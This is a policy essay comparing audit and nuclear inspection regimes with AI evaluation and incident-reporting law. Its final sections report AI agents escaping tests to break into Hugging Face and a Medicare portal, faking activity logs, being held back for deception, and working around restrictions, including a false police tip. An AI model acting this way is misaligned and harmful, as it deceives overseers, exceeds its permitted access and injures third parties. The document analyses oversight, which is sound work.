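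Developers have one advantage over the doctors in Bristol: they compete with each other. A rival that tests a company's model, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done with each other's, has less reason to protect that company than a surgeon has to protect a partner. But each company might test the other's model leniently because the other will test its model too. An outside body could reduce that risk by assigning the testers, as in the Gujarat experiment.

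The missing data may be the easiest weakness to fix. King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's promises only because both members and non-members had to report their emissions. If every AI developer had to publish a ledger of its findings and fixes, outsiders could compare developers in the same way. The ledgers would need common definitions, or the company that recorded its faults most carefully would look the most dangerous.

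## Inspectors with sanctions: accounting and nuclear power

Chemical companies in the early Responsible Care programme lost nothing by ignoring its codes. American auditors and nuclear plants work under stricter arrangements, in which inspectors visit regularly and a company with a bad result can lose money, its reputation or even its right to operate. In both industries, these arrangements followed a disaster that had discredited the earlier ones.

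### Arthur Andersen's clean report

Until 2002, America's big accounting firms reviewed each other every three years. One firm examined a sample of another's audits and reported on its quality controls. Deloitte & Touche reviewed 240 of Arthur Andersen's audits from the year ending August 31, 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review*. One of Andersen's clients was Enron, an energy company that had overstated its profits and went bankrupt in December 2001. Deloitte made extra checks because of Enron but still passed Andersen in January 2002.

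Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) reports that Deloitte criticised Andersen's record-keeping on some audits and its communication with clients' audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's auditor. These criticisms didn't change the overall verdict. According to CNN Money (2002), staff at the SEC, the financial markets regulator, wrote in a report that reviews of the five largest firms often contained major mistakes, which were then ignored in the final assessment.

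The clean report doesn't prove that Deloitte acted in bad faith. Peer review tested whether a firm had adequate procedures, and a firm with good procedures can still fail badly with one client. But with only five large firms, each reviewer could expect one of the others to review it in turn, which gave all of them a reason to be lenient. Prosecutors charged Andersen with obstructing justice in March 2002, after its staff had shredded Enron documents, and it stopped auditing public companies that August. (The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.)

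### Inspectors who don't work for a competitor

In July 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). This nonprofit corporation employs its own inspectors and can fine audit firms or bar them from auditing public companies. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Public companies and brokers must fund it through a levy, so audit firms can't weaken it by withholding fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the board's members and approves its budget.

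Each inspection report has two main parts. The first lists audits in which the firm hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion on the client's accounts. The PCAOB publishes this part but, as Aobdia notes, hides the clients' names. The second part criticises the firm's quality controls, such as how it trains staff or supervises audits, and the PCAOB initially keeps it secret.

#### Twelve months to fix the fault

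A firm has 12 months to deal with criticisms of its quality controls. If it satisfies the PCAOB, the criticisms stay secret permanently. Otherwise, according to the PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms*, the PCAOB tells the firm that it hasn't done enough, and the firm can ask the SEC to review that decision in private. The PCAOB then publishes the original criticisms unless the SEC objects. A firm that fixes a fault after the 12 months still faces publication.

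An example with invented numbers shows the strength of this arrangement, and also a weakness. Suppose fixing a fault costs a firm $4 million and publication would cost it $10 million in lost business. If an unfixed fault has an 80% chance of publication, leaving it alone has an expected cost of $8 million, so the firm fixes it. If the PCAOB instead published every criticism immediately, the firm would lose the $10 million whatever it did next. It would then have no financial reason to spend $4 million on a fix that won back only $3 million of business.

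But conditional secrecy gives firms less reason to prevent faults. Suppose prevention costs $2 million and inspectors have a 30% chance of finding the fault. Under conditional secrecy, a firm that waits expects to pay 0.3 × $4 million, or $1.2 million, so waiting is cheaper than prevention. If findings were published immediately, the firm would expect to lose 0.3 × $10 million, or $3 million, and would do better to prevent the fault.

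The public also loses information. A company choosing an auditor can't distinguish a firm that inspectors never criticised from one that privately fixed ten serious faults, unless the firms disclose this. Other audit firms can't learn from the details of those faults either.

The secrecy can last much longer than 12 months. PCAOB staff slides from the summer of 2026 give an example in which inspectors examine audits of 2024 accounts and the firm's 12 months end in March 2027. The staff propose a decision within four to nine months of that date, but past decisions have taken up to three years. If this one took three years, the public would learn about weaknesses in those audits in 2030.

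#### The publication of Deloitte's faults

The PCAOB first published such criticisms of one of the four largest firms in October 2011. They came from a May 2008 report on Deloitte, which had given Andersen a passing review. Inspectors had found that Deloitte's auditors relied too readily on what clients' managers told them, and that the firm's culture tolerated this. The criticisms were more than three years old when they were published, so Deloitte could say it had since improved, and they couldn't show whether it had.

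It is unclear how much publication hurts a large firm. Research cited by DeFond and Lennox found that American auditors didn't lose significant market share after ordinary inspection reports that were unfavourable, but a 2014 study by Albert Nagy found that smaller firms lost business when the PCAOB published criticisms of their quality controls. Only four firms are large enough to audit most of the biggest companies, so an unhappy client of Deloitte has few alternatives.

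#### What counts as a fix

The PCAOB's *Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations*, a staff discussion paper, examines 34 audit firms' attempts to address criticisms. Successful firms usually identified a specific cause and made several firm-wide changes. One traced its faults to too little planning time and changed its schedules and staffing. Unsuccessful firms often repeated training that hadn't worked before, or just asserted that they complied. At one firm, only two of the seven partners responsible for checking colleagues' audits attended the relevant training.

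Staff give most weight to how well the firm designed and documented its remedy. Good results in the next inspection can't make up for a poorly designed remedy. That makes sense for audits because inspectors see only a sample, so good results may be luck. Evaluators of AI models can rerun an attack hundreds of times, so they should give the results more weight than the plan.

### Whether inspection improved audits

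Every American firm that audits public companies is subject to inspection, so researchers lack an obvious comparison group. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015, a working version of a paper published in 2017) instead uses differences in how critical the inspection reports were. It covers audits from 2010 to 2013 of internal controls, the procedures that keep a company's accounts accurate. It compares each audit firm with itself over time and controls for changes that affected all firms in a given year.

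After more critical inspection reports, auditors more often told clients that their controls had a serious weakness. The predicted chance of such an opinion was 2.0% for an audit firm whose deficiency rate was at the 10th percentile and 5.2% for one at the 90th. The extra warnings went to clients whose accounts turned out to contain serious errors, which suggests that the auditors were finding real problems rather than just being more cautious to please the inspectors. The largest firms' fees also rose, as one would expect if they were doing more work.

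In a 2018 study using the PCAOB's confidential records of individual inspections, Daniel Aobdia found that auditors put in more effort after inspectors faulted their work, including on some audits that inspectors hadn't examined. The extra effort on unexamined audits matters because inspectors see only a small share of audits, and most investors would gain nothing if firms fixed only those.

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, measured whether investors trusted audited accounts more after the PCAOB began inspecting auditors. When a company announces unexpectedly good or bad profits, its share price should move further if investors believe the figures. The researchers compared American companies with foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB didn't yet inspect. Because inspectors took three years to reach all the smaller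 American auditors, the researchers could also compare companies whose auditors came under inspection earlier with those whose auditors came under it later.

Share prices responded almost 20% more strongly to earnings news after inspections began. This result measures investors' confidence, which could rise even if audits stayed the same. Gipper and colleagues didn't weigh the benefits of inspections against their costs. Two of the three researchers had research or advisory roles at the PCAOB, though it didn't fund the study.

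Together, the studies are good evidence that inspections improved auditors' work, because they use different methods and reach compatible results. They can't show how much of the effect came from conditional secrecy, since firms also faced fines and the publication of their deficiency rates, and, as DeFond and Lennox point out, individual auditors risked harm to their pay and promotion prospects.

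### How KPMG obtained the inspection lists

Inspections give a fair picture only if the firm doesn't know which audits inspectors will choose. KPMG, another of the four largest firms, had been getting poor inspection results. In 2015 it hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB employee, who brought confidential information, including which KPMG audits inspectors planned to examine. Another former PCAOB employee joined KPMG later, and a third person, who still worked at the PCAOB and hoped for a job at KPMG, leaked further lists.

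KPMG staff used the lists to review selected audits again and improve the paperwork before inspectors arrived. The scheme ended in early 2017 after a KPMG partner was told that an audit was on the list and reported the disclosure internally. KPMG informed the regulators and dismissed those involved. In 2019, it paid the SEC a $50 million penalty for the scheme and for its auditors' cheating on training exams.

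The sanctions that made firms take inspections seriously also gave KPMG a reason to cheat. The PCAOB was vulnerable because it recruits people who understand auditing, and many of them may later want to work for the firms they inspect. AI evaluators have the same problem. A developer could pay an evaluator's employee far more than the evaluator does, and that employee may know which tests come next. Evaluators could require a waiting period before staff join a developer and change their tests when someone leaves.

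A firm can also distort an inspection's result without stealing anything. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* found that when accounting firms inspect themselves, their audit teams can often predict which audits the firm will choose. The teams work harder on those audits, then return to their earlier level of effort after a good rating. Similarly, a developer that knows which model an evaluator will examine, and when, could improve the monitoring of that model and neglect its other models.

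### The PCAOB under pressure

The largest firms' inspection results have recently improved rapidly. The table shows the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had too little evidence, using figures from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
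| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The combined rate for the four largest firms fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. These figures don't represent all audits, because inspectors mostly choose ones they consider risky.

EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, is sceptical. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that the rate would have been 14% to 17% if the earlier trend had continued, and that the drop to 8% is very unlikely to be due to chance. The law lets firms challenge draft reports in private, and he suspects that firms persuaded the PCAOB or the SEC to remove findings. The reports on the four firms were dated up to nine weeks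 apart, with EY's last, whereas the previous year's all had the same date.

Kramer acknowledges that this is speculation. Both smaller firms in the table also improved, and Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that the PCAOB still found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits it inspected in 2025. Its inspectors were therefore still willing to criticise firms, though perhaps not the most influential ones. Outsiders can't settle whether the PCAOB has become lenient, because the law keeps both the draft findings and the firms' challenges confidential, which is meant to help firms improve.

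There are reasons to worry about the PCAOB. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC, under new leadership, replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. The PCAOB's budget fell to $362.1 million for 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025), and it has approved $350 million for 2027, according to Umesh's *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (2026).

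The rules are also loosening. In June 2026, the PCAOB proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In September, it voted to ease the quality control standard, QC 1000 (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). Firms had complained that the standard was hard to implement, so the change isn't necessarily a favour to them.

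The PCAOB is also considering inspecting fewer individual audits and concentrating on firms' overall quality controls. The staff slides suggest examining 10 to 25 audits at a low-risk large firm, plus some chosen for particular risks, compared with 64 at each of the four largest firms in 2025. If 8% of a firm's audits were deficient, a random sample of 64 would miss all of them less than 1% of the time, while a sample of 15 would do so 29% of the time. Checking a firm's systems may reveal causes of deficiencies that inspecting individual audits doesn't, but it is also closer to the kind of review that Andersen passed.

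The PCAOB still keeps some criticisms of audit firms secret unless the firms fail to fix the faults in time. It published such criticisms from one report in March 2026 and from two more in September, because the firms had missed the deadline.

### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, a valve had stuck open in the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had made a similar mistake. That reactor was running at low power and wasn't damaged. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had urged it to send operators new instructions, but the instructions hadn't reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

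The accident turned the public against nuclear power, which hurt utilities that had done nothing wrong. That December, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect every plant and share lessons among them. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that utilities became willing to accept criticism from one another because they feared that another accident, at even the least careful utility, would hurt them all.

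About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes experts borrowed from other utilities, who watch operators at work and compare what they see with INPO's standards. INPO then gives the plant a rating from 1, the best, to 5. At an annual meeting, it has shown chief executives how their plants compare, so an executive whose plant rated poorly has to face colleagues whose own plants might suffer if it had an accident.

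Utilities face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. They jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. Federal law also makes every reactor owner in the country share the cost of a serious accident if damages exceed the plant's own insurance. Each owner may have to contribute more than $150 million per reactor.

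INPO can't shut a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can. The NRC licenses reactors and keeps its own inspectors at each site. A utility that ignores INPO therefore risks scrutiny from the NRC, which can stop it from earning money.

#### Peach Bottom

Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how INPO escalated a finding above a company's managers. In the 1980s, INPO repeatedly told the owner, Philadelphia Electric, that the plant had serious problems, but little changed. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty.

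INPO considered Philadelphia Electric's recovery plan inadequate because it didn't deal with failures among senior managers. Early in 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, took his criticism to the company's board. Within months, the company's president had resigned and its chief executive had retired. The plant restarted in 1989 under new leadership.

INPO's warnings to managers had failed for several years before its approach to the board worked. By then, however, the NRC had shut the plant, Philadelphia Electric was paying for replacement electricity, and the directors had to satisfy the NRC before they could reopen the plant. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended heavily on the NRC's power, and the Peach Bottom case supports this conclusion.

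#### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant that had the earlier valve failure, found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the pressurised water.

There had been plenty of signs. Rust had clogged air filters so quickly that workers had to keep replacing them, and a photograph from 2000 shows rust-coloured deposits running down from the lid. Staff had become used to acid deposits and treated them as a cleaning problem, a clear case of normalisation of deviance. INPO visited regularly and the NRC had inspectors at the plant, but neither had found the hole.

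In 2001, after other plants found cracks in the same part of their reactors, NRC staff drafted an order for Davis-Besse to shut down by the end of the year for an inspection. The owner, FirstEnergy, objected, and the NRC agreed to wait until mid-February. The plant then stayed shut for two years. The NRC's inspector general later found that the cost to FirstEnergy had influenced the NRC's decision to wait.

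Davis-Besse shows that two sets of inspectors can miss the same fault if both rely on what the plant's staff consider normal. INPO still contributed, along with stricter regulation and better equipment, to a fall in unplanned automatic shutdowns at American reactors, from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one a year by 2000.

#### The objection to secret ratings

INPO doesn't publish its ratings or reports. A project founded by the consumer group Public Citizen sued for access to INPO reports held by the NRC, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the agency could withhold them. INPO argues that plant staff speak more openly to inspectors if their words won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit.

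That is a plausible argument, and the NRC can read the reports. But people living near a plant can't find out that INPO has rated it poorly, and researchers can't check whether low ratings predict accidents. If an accounting firm fails to fix its faults, the PCAOB eventually makes them public. INPO has no equivalent rule, so Philadelphia Electric could ignore INPO for years without the public knowing.

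### How the two systems compare with AI evaluation

The table compares both systems with the embedded assessments that OpenAI announced in November 2026.

| | Accounting | Nuclear power | OpenAI's embedded assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | The PCAOB's own staff | INPO staff and experts from other utilities | Organisations that OpenAI invites |
| Who sees the result | The public sees faulty audits, but quality-control criticisms only if the firm doesn't fix them | The utility, the NRC and, for ratings, fellow executives and the insurer | OpenAI, and the public after redactions; a board committee gets Transluce's full findings |
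| What failure costs | Publicity, fines, possibly the right to audit | Embarrassment, higher premiums, possibly a shutdown | Publicity, but no automatic penalty |
| Who can escalate | PCAOB staff to its members, who can punish the firm | INPO to the utility's directors | Transluce to the board committee |
| How a company can game it | Learn which audits inspectors will choose, or lobby the regulator | Prepare for scheduled visits, or treat a fault as routine | Narrow the access, or redact evidence |

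AI developers meet some of the conditions that helped INPO. There are few of them, their engineers can understand one another's systems, and a disaster at one would probably bring tougher rules for all. The route from Transluce to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee also resembles INPO's approach to Philadelphia Electric's directors. But the committee would be under less pressure than those directors were, because no regulator has shut down OpenAI's product.

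Competition is a larger obstacle to peer inspection. Most nuclear utilities in INPO's early years were regional monopolies, so they did not risk losing customers by showing another utility how they ran a control room. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their training methods closely. They could share incident reports more easily than host a rival's engineers for two weeks. An independent body with its own staff, like the PCAOB, therefore suits them better.

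Developers also lack an agreed standard, a schedule of compulsory inspections and a penalty for failing one. An evaluator could still copy the PCAOB's conditional secrecy if the developer agreed by contract that the evaluator could publish any fault not fixed by a deadline. The PCAOB's twelve months would be far too long. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the deadline should be a matter of weeks. The evaluator could also immediately announce the number and severity of the findings it was keeping secret, which would give the public some warning without revealing an attack.

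### Proposals for AI auditors and insurers

In a January 2026 proposal, Miles Brundage and colleagues recommend that outside auditors with secure access to confidential information check whether frontier AI developers' safety claims are true and whether their practices meet relevant standards. They define four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit deserves, ranging from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. They recommend the lowest level as a starting point for frontier developers and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

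The levels would help to prevent a repeat of the clean report Deloitte gave Andersen, which said little about how thoroughly Deloitte had looked. But a developer would suffer for a poor result only if customers, investors, insurers or governments demanded a good one, and someone would also have to inspect the auditors. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, proposed a national body to accredit AI auditors. Accreditation would let a regulator remove a careless auditor, but if developers still chose and paid their auditors, they would keep the kind of influence found in the Gujarat experiment and the studies of auditors' bias.

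Insurers could supply part of the missing penalty. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, combines a safety standard for AI agents with audits and insurance, so a business whose agent fails the audit may pay more or go without cover. Cristian Trout has proposed going further by copying nuclear power's arrangements. Developers would be liable for catastrophic accidents up to a fixed limit, even if they had not been careless, and would have to insure against them. A mutual insurer owned by the developers would then have reason to inspect all of them.

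Insurance works best for harms that are frequent enough to price and small enough to pay for. Suppose a developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing $200 million in damage and a 0.1% chance of causing $50 billion. The expected harm is $2 million plus $50 million, or $52 million a year. If the developer's policy pays at most $500 million, the insurer expects to pay $2 million plus $0.5 million, or $2.5 million a year. A premium based on that figure would reflect about 5% of the expected harm, and the insurer would have little financial reason to look for faults that could cause the $50 billion disaster.

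## What the law makes AI developers report and do

Auditors and insurers can constrain a developer only if it agrees to deal with them, but laws apply without its agreement. As of December 2026, laws in California and the European Union require AI developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, and a New York law takes effect in January 2027. Lawmakers drafted all of these laws before AI agents began breaking into other organisations' computers, and few of the incidents of 2026 clearly fit the laws' definitions.

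### The duties compared

California's law is SB 53. New York's RAISE Act has followed it closely since amendments in March 2026. The relevant rules in the EU's AI Act apply to general-purpose models powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". Companies can use a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, to show that they comply with those rules.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
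|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same developers | Providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they must report | Injury, death or catastrophic damage, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | The same | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental-rights law |
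| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | The governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Whether the public sees it | No, but a yearly anonymised summary starts in 2027 | Not as a rule | Not as a rule |
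| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Power to order a fix or withdrawal | No | No | Yes |

A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue would risk a penalty of up to $600 million under the EU's rules, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a single violation in California.

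The EU's power over the model itself may matter even more. In September 2026, a European Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). California can fine a developer for failing to report a fault, but SB 53 does not let the state make the developer fix one.

A California report also contains very little. According to the legal text reproduced by Counsel Stack, it must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause or describe a remedy. The EU's rule is better on this point because providers must also report "possible corrective measures", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. None of the three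 laws requires anyone to check that the remedy worked.

SB 53 imposes two other duties that bear on adverse findings. Large developers must follow their own published safety frameworks. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaching this duty again in September, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months, as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains. The state could learn about a dangerous model from these summaries before it hurts anyone, but they are confidential too.

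### Why the Hugging Face attack didn't count

The July attack on Hugging Face was an early test of SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law, according to Mission Local.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm, at least a bodily injury, and the attack injured nobody. The fourth covers deception by a model, but only if the incident meets several conditions at once:

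- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.
- The way it did so demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought it uncertain whether the attack met any of these conditions, and the last seemed hardest to meet. When they wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's investigation, published in late August after Snow had given the state's view, found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That strengthens the case that the agents were deceptive. But someone would still have to show that the incident demonstrated a higher risk of catastrophe, which lawyers could dispute for months.

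The definition's deeper fault is that a developer has no duty to report an incident until it knows how serious the incident is. Arnold and Llerena point out that a report is supposed to help the authorities determine the seriousness. An engineer who sees agents leaving each other messages can't tell on the first day whether this is deception or a harmless quirk.

A spokesperson for the emergency office defended the state by telling Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every security breach involving an AI developer. That is fair, because ordinary hackers attack AI companies too and other laws deal with them. But a law about dangerous AI models should probably cover a model that escapes a test and breaks into another company. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

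State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and no court has interpreted the bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits. The loss of those audits is easier to establish, since the outsiders who examined the attack needed OpenAI's permission and had to work within the limits it set.

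*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a review of how California should implement SB 53, says the state needs to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Compliance is hard for outsiders to check because the reports are confidential. A developer that has filed nothing may have had no reportable incident or may have broken the law.

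### Enforcement so far

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could act without an incident report. He opened an investigation in August, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how strictly it controlled its tests and missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer, as Wells (2026) reports in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*.

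If Bonta wins, the court could order OpenAI to change how it tests models, which the state can't do under SB 53. But a lawsuit is slow and starts after the damage is done. Other states have also used general laws. In August a coalition of 15 demanded answers from OpenAI. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the coalition told the company to stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack. Alabama is investigating whether OpenAI broke the state's consumer-protection law.

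Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the European AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the office questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic about a model that had gained access to three outside organisations. The office sent the requests because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. A request for information is a mild step, but a company can't decline one from the office as it could decline one from an evaluator.

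### Federal pressure without a federal law

Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI, so the federal government has relied on voluntary agreements and on powers meant for other purposes. In June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

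But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

Losing its two best models for 19 days probably hurt Anthropic more than a $1 million fine would have. Yet a developer can learn little from a sanction if it doesn't know the standard behind it. According to The Information, the administration was refusing in early November to release information about the testing framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell which findings would make the government block a model, or whether it treats all companies alike.

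The White House Accord, which AI executives signed with Trump in September, is also voluntary. OpenAI cites it for its embedded assessments, and it may have encouraged the company to start them, but it gives neither METR nor Apollo a legal right to more access if OpenAI narrows their work. A company that breaks such a promise while publicly claiming to honour it could still be sued for misleading people, as Bonta's case against OpenAI suggests.

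### Whether EU law reaches models that nobody can buy

The most dangerous incidents of 2026 often involved models that their developers were still testing. There is a serious argument that the EU's rules don't apply to such models.

The AI Act's duties apply to companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point. The Act's preamble adds that the duties shouldn't apply to a model used purely for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. A developer could therefore argue that the Act doesn't cover an unreleased model in a research cluster in California. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the summer's incidents.

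There are also good arguments that the duties apply before release. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use, and the word "development" would add little if the duties began only at release. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life also begins with its first large training run. The exception for internal processes is hard to apply when an agent breaks into somebody else's servers, because the process is then no longer purely internal.

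*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack, but that the rule may not cover future incidents. The attacking agents ran on two models, the released GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for not reporting the attack if every agent had run on the unreleased model.

A developer that later puts a model on the market has to account for risks from its development, so the exemption is strongest for models the developer never sells. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back in September because of deception and other faults, might therefore never come under these rules, even if OpenAI kept using it internally.

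Another obstacle is that EU law defines a serious incident by harm that has happened, as *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* points out, so even alarming near misses don't count. It is also unclear how bad the harm has to be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that the Act may not have required a report that OpenAI filed. But OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, involving the software distribution service RubyGems. The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

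SB 53 explicitly covers internal use but hardly any of the incidents that occur during it, while the EU's definition includes more kinds of harm but perhaps applies to fewer models. A law that covered internal models, as SB 53 does, but set a lower threshold for harm would have applied to most of the cases below.

### The Medicare breach

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI research model got into a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 84 days later, on September 10, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*.

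None of the three AI laws clearly required the developer to report the break-in, because nobody was injured, the victim was outside the EU, and New York's law wasn't in force. Even a report under SB 53 would have gone to California, since the law doesn't require a developer to notify the organisation its model broke into. Data-breach laws don't fill this gap well, because they usually require the organisation that held the data to give notice, and that organisation may not know about the breach.

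OpenAI voluntarily notified the agency and said its review had found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The statement is useful, but OpenAI was judging the effects of its own model's intrusion.

The Australian government announced the breach about two weeks after OpenAI's notice. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government said the agent had accessed public and non-public files. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) adds that three other government systems may have been compromised. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long", but *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that revealed delays in Canberra too.

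If OpenAI found the intrusion only in late August, while reviewing old logs after the Hugging Face attack, its September 10 notice could have met SB 53's 15-day limit, which runs from discovery. Such a deadline punishes a company for reporting a known incident late but not for failing to notice one. To address that failure, a law would also have to require adequate monitoring.

### OpenAI's 19 published cases

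By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Fortune reported that most dated from May or June, so the public learned of them months later. No law required OpenAI to publish any of them, and few would have met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them, since other developers can look for the same behaviour in their own systems.

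But outsiders can't tell how complete a list is when the company compiles it itself. Reuters, not OpenAI, revealed that agents had hijacked a German website in May, according to Mission Local. When Bonta announced California's lawsuit, he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The gap between 19 and 80 doesn't prove that OpenAI hid anything, because the two totals may use different definitions and cover different periods. A legal definition of an incident, applied to every developer, would settle how complete OpenAI's list is and allow comparisons between companies.

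### Anthropic's October report

On October 9, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it apparently led no detective to investigate an innocent person. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, which the police called "unacceptable".

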